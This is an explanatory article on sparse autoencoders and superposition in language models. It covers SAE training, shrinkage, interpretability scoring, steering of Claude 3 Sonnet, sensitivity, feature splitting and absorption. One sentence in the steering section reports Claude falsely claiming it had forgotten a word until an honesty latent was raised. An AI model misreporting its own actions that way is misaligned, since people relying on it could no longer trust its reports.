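# Can sparse autoencoders resolve superposition into monosemantic features?

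## How a sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal signals of a larger one, usually a language model, to split those signals into parts people can understand. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal components produce its behaviour. Two papers from autumn 2023 made the case for using it on language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) concluded that SAEs can resolve superposition, in which a network stores many concepts in few dimensions by letting them overlap. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic argued that an SAE's units are far easier to interpret than the model's own neurons.

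A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers, the layer's activation, for every token. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, layers pass information through the residual stream, a running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Each layer also contains a block of neurons, and each neuron's output is one number in that block's activation.

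Interpreting an activation one neuron at a time mostly fails because a neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts. A monosemantic neuron would respond to only one. Bricken and colleagues studied a small transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, and found a neuron that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Someone who sees this neuron fire learns very little about what the model is processing.

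### More features than dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) develops the superposition hypothesis, which earlier researchers had only sketched. A feature here is a concept that the model represents as a direction in activation space. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. The hypothesis is that models use these almost perpendicular directions to store more features than they have dimensions. Because the directions overlap slightly, the features interfere with each other. When one feature is active, every feature that overlaps with it looks slightly active too.

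The hypothesis assumes that features are directions, so that an activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature on that token. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". The hypothesis also assumes sparsity, meaning that only a few of the many features are active at once. For example, most text is not in Korean and does not contain an HTTP request, so the features for these two rarely interfere with each other.

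Elhage and colleagues showed the effect of sparsity in a tiny network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, have since proved how large the gain from superposition can be in a similar network. Without superposition, the error that a network with d dimensions can remove grows in proportion to d. With superposition, very rare features and a cubic activation function, it grows in proportion to d³. This advantage disappears with a purely linear decoder, so it depends on nonlinearity as well as sparsity.

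An example from the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why, and is small enough to check by hand. It has three features but only two dimensions. The features' directions have length 1 and are at 120 degrees to each other in the plane, so the dot product of any two is −0.5. Reading a feature back means taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction and applying a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

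| Features active, each at strength 1 | Dot products with the three directions | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the interference is negative, so the ReLU removes it and recovery is exact. When two are active, the readout recovers the correct pair at half their true strength. When all three are active, their directions cancel and the activation is the same as if none were active, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases. Recovery from superposition therefore depends on how many features are active together, and any such method can work only if the model's activations are sparse enough.

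### Encoder, decoder and loss

The toy example specifies its three directions, but in a trained language model nobody knows the directions or how many there are. An SAE has to learn them from activations alone, without concept labels.

Its first half, the encoder, takes an activation x, subtracts a learned offset b, computes a dot product with each of a large number of learned directions, adds a learned bias for each, and applies a ReLU:

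z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

The rows of the matrix E are the encoder's directions, and c holds the biases. Each entry of z is a hidden unit of the SAE, called a latent. Many papers also call latents "features", which assumes that they match something in the model. An SAE usually has many more latents than x has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on their 512 neurons, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used up to about 34 million on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

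The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation. Every latent has a direction of its own, and the decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's value and adds up the results:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The directions d₁ to dₘ form the SAE's dictionary. Ideally, each lies along the direction of one of the model's features. Cunningham and colleagues used the same directions in the encoder and decoder, reasoning that the direction that detects a feature should also define it. Bricken and colleagues let the SAE learn the two sets separately.

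Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, averaged over a very large sample of activations (8 billion, in Anthropic's first experiments):

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latent values, weighted by λ. Ideally, the penalty would be on L0, the number of active latents, but a count stays constant under small changes to the weights, so it provides no useful gradient for training. L1 is the usual substitute. It needs a safeguard, because halving every latent and doubling the length of every dictionary direction would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by fixing each direction's length at 1, while Templeton and colleagues multiply each latent's penalty by the length of its direction.

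This loss has no term for what the features mean or for what the model later does with x. Researchers hope that if the activation really is a sparse sum of feature directions, the sparse description with the lowest loss will use those same directions.

### Why Anthropic chose a weak algorithm

Finding a sparse sum of unknown directions is an old problem called dictionary learning, and mathematicians have stronger tools for it than an SAE. In the 120-degree example with two active features, a solver that searches for the smallest non-negative combination of directions equal to the activation finds the correct strengths, 1 and 1, while the dot product and ReLU found 0.5 and 0.5. Changing the weights and bias would not fix this, because any ReLU readout that is correct when one feature is active, and zero when none is, must be wrong for some pair. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear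 readout that works for every combination needs a number of dimensions that grows almost quadratically with the number of features active at once, whereas sparse optimisation can work with linear growth.

Bricken and colleagues tried several of the classic methods but chose the SAE, partly because it scales easily to billions of activations. They also worried that iterative methods might be "too strong". The exact version of the sparse recovery problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, and a transformer layer certainly doesn't solve it in one pass. A powerful solver might therefore find structure that is present in the activations but that the model itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder is a linear map followed by a ReLU, much like the model's own neuron layers, so it should have about the same ability to separate features.

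This argument is sensible, but it relies on resemblance. It makes an SAE less likely to find things the model cannot use but does not rule this out, and Shi and colleagues note that it has not yet been tested empirically. A weak encoder can also miss or misjudge features that the model reads over several layers.

### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty has a side effect that one can derive in two lines. Suppose a single feature is active with strength a, no other feature interferes, and one latent has exactly the right direction. If the latent takes the value z, the loss is

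(a − z)² + λz

Setting the derivative with respect to z to zero gives z = a − λ/2. For a = 1 and λ = 0.2, the best value is 0.9. Perfect reconstruction would give a loss of 0.2, all from the penalty, while a latent of 0.9 gives 0.01 in error and 0.18 in penalty, for a total of 0.19. This effect, called shrinkage, makes the SAE underestimate the strength of features and set any feature weaker than λ/2 to zero.

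Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, gave this derivation and then looked for the effect in Pythia-70M, a small open language model. In every layer but the last, the reconstructions had on average less than 90% of the length of the original activations. The one-feature formula does not fully explain this shrinkage. It predicts that the size of the correction a latent needs does not depend on how often its feature occurs, but the measured corrections depended substantially on frequency.

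Three later designs address shrinkage by separating the choice of which latents fire from the estimate of how strongly they fire. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, introduces the Gated SAE, in which one part of the encoder switches latents on or off and another sets their values. The L1 penalty applies only to the switch. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, the Gated SAE eliminated shrinkage and needed about half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction.

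TopK SAEs drop the L1 penalty. The encoder keeps the k largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses L0 directly. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) checked for shrinkage by fixing which latents were active and then searching for the values that gave the best reconstruction. The values tended to rise in standard SAEs, as expected if the penalty had held them down, but not in TopK SAEs. This adjustment closed only part of the gap in reconstruction quality between the two designs, which suggests that shrinkage is not the only harm L1 does. The drawback of TopK is that every token gets the same number of latents, whether it is a comma or a dense technical term. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, uses TopK specifically to avoid shrinkage.

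*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) introduced the JumpReLU SAE, which gives each latent its own threshold. Suppose a latent's input is 1 when its feature is present, and interference can push it to 0.3 when the feature is absent. An ordinary ReLU can remove this interference only by subtracting 0.3 from every input, which reduces the true 1 to 0.7. A JumpReLU zeroes anything up to 0.3 and leaves the 1 unchanged. The penalty is L0 itself, the number of active latents. Because a count has no useful gradient, training estimates one from the tokens whose inputs fall very close to the threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, these SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well as Gated and TopK SAEs with the same number of active latents.

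### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Better reconstruction helps only if superposition is what makes neurons hard to interpret, and there are other possible causes. Before turning to SAEs, Bricken and colleagues tried to train models that could not use superposition, in the extreme case by letting only one neuron fire at a time. The neurons were still polysemantic.

Their explanation uses a model with one neuron that either fires or stays silent. The data contain four equally common features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one is present at a time, and each calls for a different next token. Language models train on cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model can give A's token a probability of 1, but it has to split its probability among three tokens the other three quarters of the time, for an average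 loss of (3/4) ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though no directions overlap.

Shi and colleagues describe an even simpler way for neurons to become polysemantic. Two features on perpendicular directions are not in superposition, but if those directions lie at 45 degrees to the neurons, both neurons respond to both features. An SAE, or any other method that finds the right directions, can separate these features. But an SAE can only separate features that produce different activations, so it cannot separate A and B in the one-neuron model. A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence for superposition. The SAE's own latents are less prone to merging features because they are trained with squared-error loss, which, unlike cross-entropy,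 does not generally favor merging.

### Three claims in one

To say that SAEs resolve superposition into monosemantic features is to make at least three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The most modest claim for sparse autoencoders is that their latents are interpretable, meaning that a person can describe when a given latent fires and the description stays accurate on new text. The first experiments mostly addressed this claim.

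A much stronger claim is that the latents are the features the model itself stores and computes with. Low reconstruction error cannot establish this, because different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations, and an SAE may spread one feature over several latents. An SAE could also pick up regularities in the training text that play no part in the model's computation. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features, and Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they had no rigorous way to test whether their latents faithfully capture what the model computes.

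The last claim is that the latents are useful, for example for detecting a concept in a model's activations or for steering, which changes the model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening a direction in its activations. Testing this claim requires comparing the latents with simpler tools such as the linear probe, a classifier trained on activations with labelled examples of one concept. A dictionary might outperform these tools without finding the model's true units, and finding them all would not guarantee that it does.

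## Evidence that the learned latents are interpretable

A description of when a latent fires can be wrong because the latent also fires where the concept is absent (poor specificity) or doesn't fire in some places where it is present (poor sensitivity). For example, a latent for Arabic script would have poor specificity if it also fired on recipes, and poor sensitivity if it missed half of all Arabic text. The early studies concentrated on specificity because polysemantic neurons lack it.

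Most of the early evidence comes from three studies. Cunningham and colleagues (September 2023) trained SAEs on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Bricken and colleagues (October 2023) studied the one-layer transformer, focusing on a dictionary of 4,096 latents. Templeton and colleagues (May 2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet.

### Scoring a description by its predictions

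A dictionary has too many latents for people to inspect individually, so Cunningham and colleagues used language models to write and test descriptions of them, following a method that OpenAI researchers had devised for neurons. They ran the model on 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens each and recorded each latent's value on every token. GPT-4 read five of the fragments that most strongly activated a given latent and wrote a description of that latent. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the latent's value on every token of ten other fragments, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random. The latent's interpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and true values.

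Each latent's score measures how well a written description predicts its activations. The first five latents in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57. GPT-4 described one of them, which scored 0.55, as responding to the letter W. It described the highest-scoring latent as responding to the number 5 and, less strongly, to personal names and some nouns, which is a description of a polysemantic latent. A latent can therefore score quite well even when its description is a list of unrelated things.

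Cunningham and colleagues compared the interpretability scores of 150 latents with those of 150 directions from each of four alternatives. These were the residual stream's own coordinates (its counterpart to neurons), random directions, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, and independent component analysis (ICA), which finds directions whose values are as statistically independent as possible. In the early layers, the latents scored far higher than all four. By layer 4 they scored about the same as ICA, and in the last layer they had almost no advantage.

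It is unclear from the scores whether SAEs work less well in late layers or the scoring does. Late latents are often easiest to describe by the tokens they make more likely, but GPT-4 was given only the text that made them fire. For example, one latent in the last layer fires inside parentheses and predicts the closing parenthesis.

Dictionaries with fewer latents than the activation has dimensions scored about as well on interpretability as larger ones. The advantage of SAEs over other methods is therefore not in itself evidence of superposition, since an SAE could gain it by finding directions that are easier to interpret than the coordinate axes, even if it found no more directions than there are dimensions.

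Bricken and colleagues tested whether descriptions of latents predict their effects on the model's output. Anthropic's Claude 2 described each latent, then used the description to judge which of 100 tokens the latent would make more likely. Half were tokens the latent promotes, and half were random. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. Claude had seen the latent's ten most promoted tokens when it wrote the description, which made the test a little easier, though those ten were not in the test.

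"Towards Monosemanticity" gives more weight to human judgement than to any automated score. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which. He used a scale up to 14 that covered his confidence in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the activating text and the promoted tokens. Many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic if one reads only the examples that activate them most strongly, so he rated 412 ranges of activation, from weak to strong, across 162 latents and neurons. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, which means that he could not form a hypothesis for the typical neuron.

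The rater had also helped to write the scale, and the sample was small and left out the 460 latents that never or almost never fired. A 12-point gap is hard to explain by bias alone, but an outside check is stronger evidence. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who was not involved in the work, trained an SAE on a different one-layer model and found that a significant fraction of its latents were interpretable. However, more than half of all its latents belonged to a cluster that almost never fired. Nearly all of these had the same encoder direction, and he could not work out what it meant.

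Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus describe 100 random latents and 100 random neurons from Claude 3 Sonnet, then predict their activations from the descriptions. The predictions were again significantly more accurate for the latents on average. They also checked whether the SAE had simply rediscovered neurons from earlier layers. For 82% of the latents they sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent.

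All these automated scores depend on the mix of text in the test. When Cunningham and colleagues used only random fragments, scores fell substantially, though the latents still scored higher than the alternatives. When Bricken and colleagues weighted their examples by how often they occur in ordinary text, many latents' scores dropped to nearly zero, while neurons' scores fell less. This happened because the concepts are rare. If a latent fires on one token in a thousand, a description that wrongly predicts firing on 1% of other tokens produces ten false alarms for every true case. Bricken and colleagues therefore considered the weighted score misleading, but it does suggest that many descriptions good enough to tell strong examples from random text could not pick out the latent's activity in a normal document. Automated scoring also favours latents that respond to a single token, which SAEs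 find even in a model with random weights.

### The Arabic-script latent

A short program can detect a few concepts without a language model or human rater. One is Arabic script, whose characters occupy known blocks of Unicode. Bricken and colleagues ran a series of tests comparing one of their latents with such a detector.

Arabic script makes up 81% of the tokens on which this latent fires, more than 600 times its 0.13% share of the training tokens. The 81% figure falls to 25% when the latent is barely active and rises to 98% when its value is above 5. Across 40 million tokens, the correlation between the latent and the detector was 0.74.

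The correlation is imperfect partly because the latent does not fire on some Arabic text. In a random sample, it did not fire on any of the five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another Arabic latent fired in exactly those places. When the model splits a character into two tokens, this latent usually fires only on the second, and another latent fires on the first. Several latents together therefore represent Arabic script, and calling any one of them "the Arabic latent" is a simplification.

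The next tests examined how the latent affects the model's output, to help rule out that it only reflects a pattern in the training text. In an ablation, the researchers subtracted the latent's contribution from the activation and ran the rest of the model. Arabic tokens became less likely, and the only tokens that became more likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts. The researchers then gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, which it would normally continue, and pinned the latent at its highest observed value. The model generated text consistent with interpreting the latent as one for Arabic script.

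No single neuron matches the Arabic script latent. Bricken and colleagues looked at the 20 examples that most strongly activated each neuron and found only one example of Arabic script across all the neurons. The neuron whose activity correlated best with the latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Someone studying this model neuron by neuron would probably have missed that it represents Arabic script separately.

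They acknowledged choosing this latent and three others because a program can recognise the concepts. The other three had correlations of 0.8 for DNA sequences, 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. The base64 figure seems to be low mostly because the detector also counts hexadecimal strings, for which the dictionary has a separate latent. So even with the easiest concepts, a mismatch may come from the test rather than the latent, and no such detector exists for something like "text about fantasy games".

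### Abstract concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet

Most of the latents that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet are of this harder kind. To measure specificity, they had Claude 3 Opus rate from 0 to 3 how well the text matched the latent's description, for about 1,000 activations of each of four latents. They chose latents with simple descriptions so that the ratings would be reliable. The strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge latent are almost all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones also occur on references to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and tourist attractions.

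The same latent fires on text in other languages. The researchers took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian, Greek and Vietnamese, and removed any English. In every case, the Golden Gate latent had the highest average activation in the dictionary. It also fires on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. For one picture, it was the most active latent after the researchers excluded latents that also fired on a photograph of Taylor Swift. They selected the pictures by hand, so this shows that transfer to images occurs but not how reliable it is.

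The researchers tested a latent for errors in code more thoroughly, repeatedly looking for a simpler description of it. The latent fired on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a Python function and on the same mistake in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. Nor was it simply a typo detector, since it ignored the same misspelling in an English sentence and fired on typo-free code that divided by zero or passed an invalid input to a function. They concluded that it represents a broad range of coding errors, though probably not all of them, since other latents seem to cover other kinds.

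This is a better method than reading the top examples and naming what they have in common, because each new test could have refuted the description. But it is slow, and nobody has done it for more than a tiny fraction of the millions of latents in these dictionaries.

### Editing the model through its latents

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether a few latents carry a specific piece of information. They used indirect object identification, a task in which a model completes sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the right answer is "Bob". They ran Pythia-410M on a version with Vanessa in place of Bob and recorded the latents in layer 11. Then they ran the original sentence and changed selected latents, one after another, to their values from the Vanessa version. If a few latents carry the name, changing them should make the model predict "Vanessa".

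They measured how far the model's predictions remained from those for the Vanessa sentence. They could get equally close by changing fewer latents than PCA components, and the total edit was smaller. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, so sparsity seems to concentrate the information. The test covered one task with 50 examples, and PCA was the only outside method compared. The sparser dictionaries also could not bring the predictions as close to the target, because their reconstructions lose more of the activation.

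In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues used ablation to look for intermediate steps in reasoning. They asked the model for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then set each active latent to zero and measured how much the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" changed. The five latents with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which are close to the steps a person would take. When the question was about his team's biggest rival, the California and Los Angeles latents had little effect. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effects, so a strongly active latent may contribute very little to the answer. The researchers described the example as somewhat cherry-picked, and for some other prompts the method found no interesting intermediate steps.

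The most famous results in "Scaling Monosemanticity" come from steering. Each experiment clamped one latent to a chosen value on every token, left the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct unchanged, and let the model continue. With the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its maximum activation, Claude identified itself as the bridge. With the code-error latent at three times its maximum, Claude invented an error message for correct code. With the same latent at minus five times its maximum, Claude predicted the output that faulty code would have produced without the fault. When asked to forget a word, Claude claimed that it had, but raising a latent for openness and honesty made it admit that it could not.

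These results are striking, but interesting effects usually required setting a latent to values beyond the range it reaches by itself, and the ReLU prevents an unsteered latent from ever being negative. Templeton and colleagues suspect that they needed such extreme values because a latent normally fires together with several related ones, and they were changing only one. Steering is good evidence that later layers connect a direction with the concept in its description, but weaker evidence about what the latent does at ordinary strength, which ablation tests better.

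### Weak activations

In both Anthropic studies, specificity was high when latents fired strongly and fell as they fired more weakly. A latent may fire weakly because the model represents the concept as less likely to be present, or because the text is about something related. But the latent's direction may also be slightly wrong, so that it picks up part of a neighbouring feature, or the latent's description may be too narrow.

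Templeton and colleagues were not very worried about weak activations, because the strongest activations affect the model's behaviour most, and setting very weak ones to zero can improve specificity without adding much reconstruction error. The first reason follows almost directly from the architecture in a one-layer model, where a latent's effect on the output is nearly proportional to its value. For larger models, Bricken and colleagues conceded that it rests on heuristic arguments. Anyone using a latent as a detector also has to decide what a weak activation means.

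### Silent latents

Sensitivity is harder to measure because a researcher has to find text that contains the concept without using the latent to find it. Templeton and colleagues could not do this rigorously at scale, and the Wikipedia sentences were their one basic check. They also pointed out that a latent may represent something narrower than its description, in which case an inaccurate description would make the latent appear insensitive.

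Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested latents without using descriptions of them. They gave a language model 15 passages on which a latent fires and asked it to write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the fraction of the new passages on which it fires. They applied this method to a public SAE with about a million latents, trained on the small model Gemma 2 2B.

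Most latents did well, but of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on an automated interpretability test, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth. These latents look monosemantic to anyone who reads only the text on which they fire. To check whether the new passages were at fault, the researchers mixed some that had failed to activate a latent with genuine examples and asked people to judge them blind. The judges rated 79% of the failures indistinguishable from the latent's real examples, almost the same as the 83% for passages on which it had fired.

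About 6% of interpretable latents had poor sensitivity, but this figure comes from a favourable sample. Tian and colleagues excluded latents that fired too rarely and those that often stopped firing when they shortened the surrounding text, which removed 79% of the 10,000 latents they had drawn. Their definition of sensitivity is also generous, because a latent only has to fire on text like its own examples, not whenever the concept is present. A latent that responded only to the second half of split Arabic characters could get a perfect score and still miss most Arabic text.

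Low sensitivity isn't always a defect, though. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026), a study of TopK SAEs, tests whether a latent that is active on a passage stays active on a paraphrase of it. Some rare latents may track a particular word or grammatical feature, and these should stop activating when the paraphrase removes it.

The most important result for the method as a whole is that latents in larger dictionaries tend to be less sensitive. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with about a million. Sensitivity also fell with size in all seven SAE designs they tested on smaller dictionaries. Researchers generally train larger dictionaries to capture rarer concepts, but the latents in them are then more likely to fail to activate when they should.

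## Whether the latents are the model's own units

A latent can be easy to describe without being one of the units the model computes with. If the latents in a dictionary were those units, they should account for nearly everything in an activation, and a second SAE trained on the same model should learn the same ones. SAEs have so far fallen short on both tests, though the size of the shortfall depends a good deal on the measure used.

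### What the reconstruction leaves out

Bricken and colleagues replaced the activations of their model's neurons with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Their main dictionary worsened the predictions 21% as much as setting all the neurons to zero, so it recovered 79% of the neurons' contribution. A dictionary with 131,072 latents and a weaker sparsity penalty recovered 94.5%.

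Figures like these make an SAE look better than it is when deleting the layer would greatly increase the loss. For example, if deletion raises a model's loss from 2 to 12 and the SAE's reconstruction raises it to 2.5, the SAE recovers 95% of the lost performance, as measured by loss. But a model with a loss of 2.5 may be far less capable than one with a loss of 2.

Templeton and colleagues' SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations, using fewer than 300 latents per token on average. To find out which concepts the SAEs had missed, the researchers gave the model a phrase naming each concept. A person then read descriptions of the five most active latents on the last token and judged whether any of them singled out that concept. Claude could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the 34-million-latent dictionary had latents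 for only about 60% of the boroughs.

Whether a concept gets its own latent depends mostly on how common it is. Templeton and colleagues checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A dictionary with N live latents had an even chance of containing a concept that occurs slightly less than once in N tokens. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. This left about 12 million live latents, so a concept needed to occur roughly once in 12 million tokens to have an even chance of being included. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

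A reconstruction can preserve information about a concept even if the dictionary has no latent for it. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City, but anyone searching the dictionary for a New York City latent would not find one.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and fitted a linear map from activations to each SAE's errors. The map predicted between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. In the middle layers, with L0 fixed, the part of the activation that neither the SAE nor the map could explain stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew. If the error consisted only of concepts too rare for the dictionary, this part would have shrunk steadily.

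This leftover "nonlinear" error damages the model's predictions in proportion to its size. It also seems to contain fewer undiscovered features than the rest of the error. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each kind of error, those trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed it less well and had less interpretable latents. A stronger method of choosing the active latents reduced the nonlinear error only slightly, so the SAE's weak encoder is probably not the main cause. Some features may not be single directions, since earlier work found that Mistral and Llama models represent some concepts as circles.

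It is less clear whether SAE errors are unusually harmful for their size. According to Engels and colleagues, Gurnee (2024) found that these errors increased a model's loss more than random perturbations of the same length. In two later studies, the gap disappeared when the comparison perturbation pointed from one real activation toward another. A model may be insensitive to most random directions, which would make them a poor baseline.

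### Splitting

Larger dictionaries also split concepts that smaller ones represent with a single latent. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64 text in a dictionary of 512 latents, three in one of 4,096, and many more in one of 16,384. Of three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, the smallest had one San Francisco latent, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven.

The three base64 latents show that splitting can reveal real distinctions. One fires mainly on letters and another on digits. The digit latent gives less weight to digits as the next token, which makes sense because the tokenizer would have merged two adjacent digits into one token. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers decoded the strings on which it fired and found ordinary text. The one-layer model was making a distinction that nobody had thought to look for.

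Bricken and colleagues interpret feature splitting as a gain in resolution. They conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of features, and that each latent in a smaller one covers a cluster of similar features. If so, choosing the "correct" dictionary size matters little. But they also observed that latents at one size can both split and merge to form those at the next, so the refinement does not form a neat tree. Tian and colleagues found that latents in larger dictionaries more often fail to activate on text similar to their activating examples, which is also hard to reconcile with a pure gain in resolution.

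Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) take the opposing view in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. The model would determine a canonical set of units, regardless of the dictionary size the researcher chooses. The New York example shows why this is hard to achieve. One dictionary may contain a latent for the city while another composes it from two broader latents, and both can reconstruct the activation. Which one training produces depends on the space available in the dictionary and the penalty for an extra active latent, neither of which is a fact about the model.

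Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, accept part of this by defining monosemanticity only relative to a set of concepts at a stated level of detail. By their definition, a San Francisco latent is monosemantic if the concepts are cities and polysemantic if they are landmarks. This definition works for someone who wants explanations at a particular level, but using it means giving up the idea that the SAE discovers the right level by itself.

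### Absorption

When a feature splits, the new latents together at least still cover the original concept. In feature absorption, a general latent remains but stops firing on some of its examples, because a more specific latent fires on them instead.

The sparsity penalty favors merging a general feature into a more specific one. Suppose a model has one feature for words that begin with S and another for the word "snake", with perpendicular directions p and q of length 1. "Snake" has both features, so its activation is p + q. A dictionary with directions p and q reconstructs it with both latents at strength 1, giving an L1 penalty of 2. If a merged direction halfway between the two, (p + q)/√2, replaces q, that latent alone reconstructs "snake" perfectly at strength √2, giving an L1 penalty of about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct "sand", whose activation is p, with the general latent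 at strength 1. Merging therefore lowers the penalty without increasing reconstruction error.

An encoder can easily implement this. If the general latent reads the direction p − q, its dot product is 1 on "sand" and 0 on "snake". If the merged latent reads √2 q, it gets 0 on "sand" and √2 on "snake". The general latent then looks like a detector for words beginning with S but doesn't fire on "snake". Penalising L0 instead of L1 doesn't remove the incentive, since merging also reduces the number of active latents from two to one.

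Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues identified absorption in SAEs trained on real language models. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) reports that they found changing an SAE's size or sparsity did not resolve it. Absorption is a more serious problem for monitoring than for browsing, because the text on which a latent fires does not show the cases where it should have fired but didn't.

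Matryoshka SAEs partly remedy absorption. They nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, and each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation by itself. The smallest has no room for a "snake" latent, so its general latent has to cover "snake" too. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) found that some absorption remains, especially in very sparse SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs for Pythia-160M scored 86 with 20 active latents per token and 97 with 160 (higher is better).

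Their own addition is to replace 30% of the input tokens with "..." while collecting activations for SAE training, which breaks up the co-occurrence patterns that encourage absorption. At 20 active latents, this raised the score from 86 to 88 on Pythia-160M and from 91 to 95 on Gemma 2 2B. At 80 and 160 active latents, it slightly lowered the Gemma scores.

### Agreement between training runs

If latents reflect the model, they should not depend on the SAE's random initialization. Bricken and colleagues ran a harder version of this test by training two transformers from different random initializations and an SAE on each. They matched each latent in one SAE to the latent in the other whose activity on the same text correlated with it most. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the two models' neurons matched the same way.

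Paulo and Belrose (2025) got a much less encouraging result from what should be an easier test. They found that about 70% of latents differed between SAEs trained on the same model and data with different seeds, according to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). This is compatible with Bricken and colleagues' result because the two studies measured different things. Bricken and colleagues let several latents share one partner and reported a typical correlation, without a cut-off for counting two latents as the same. They also compared when latents fire, and two latents can fire on much the same text while their directions differ.

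Later work traces some of the disagreement to causes that better training could fix. In many models, activations vary mostly along a single direction, the first principal component. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* examined five such models and found that only 5–11% of the 50 most important latents recurred across seeds, against 47–63% of all latents. If the model determined its important features most strongly, the top 50 should have recurred more often than the rest. They recurred less often because each SAE covers the dominant direction with a different set of latents. Removing that direction from the SAE's input raised the share of the top 50 that recurred to 73–99.5%.

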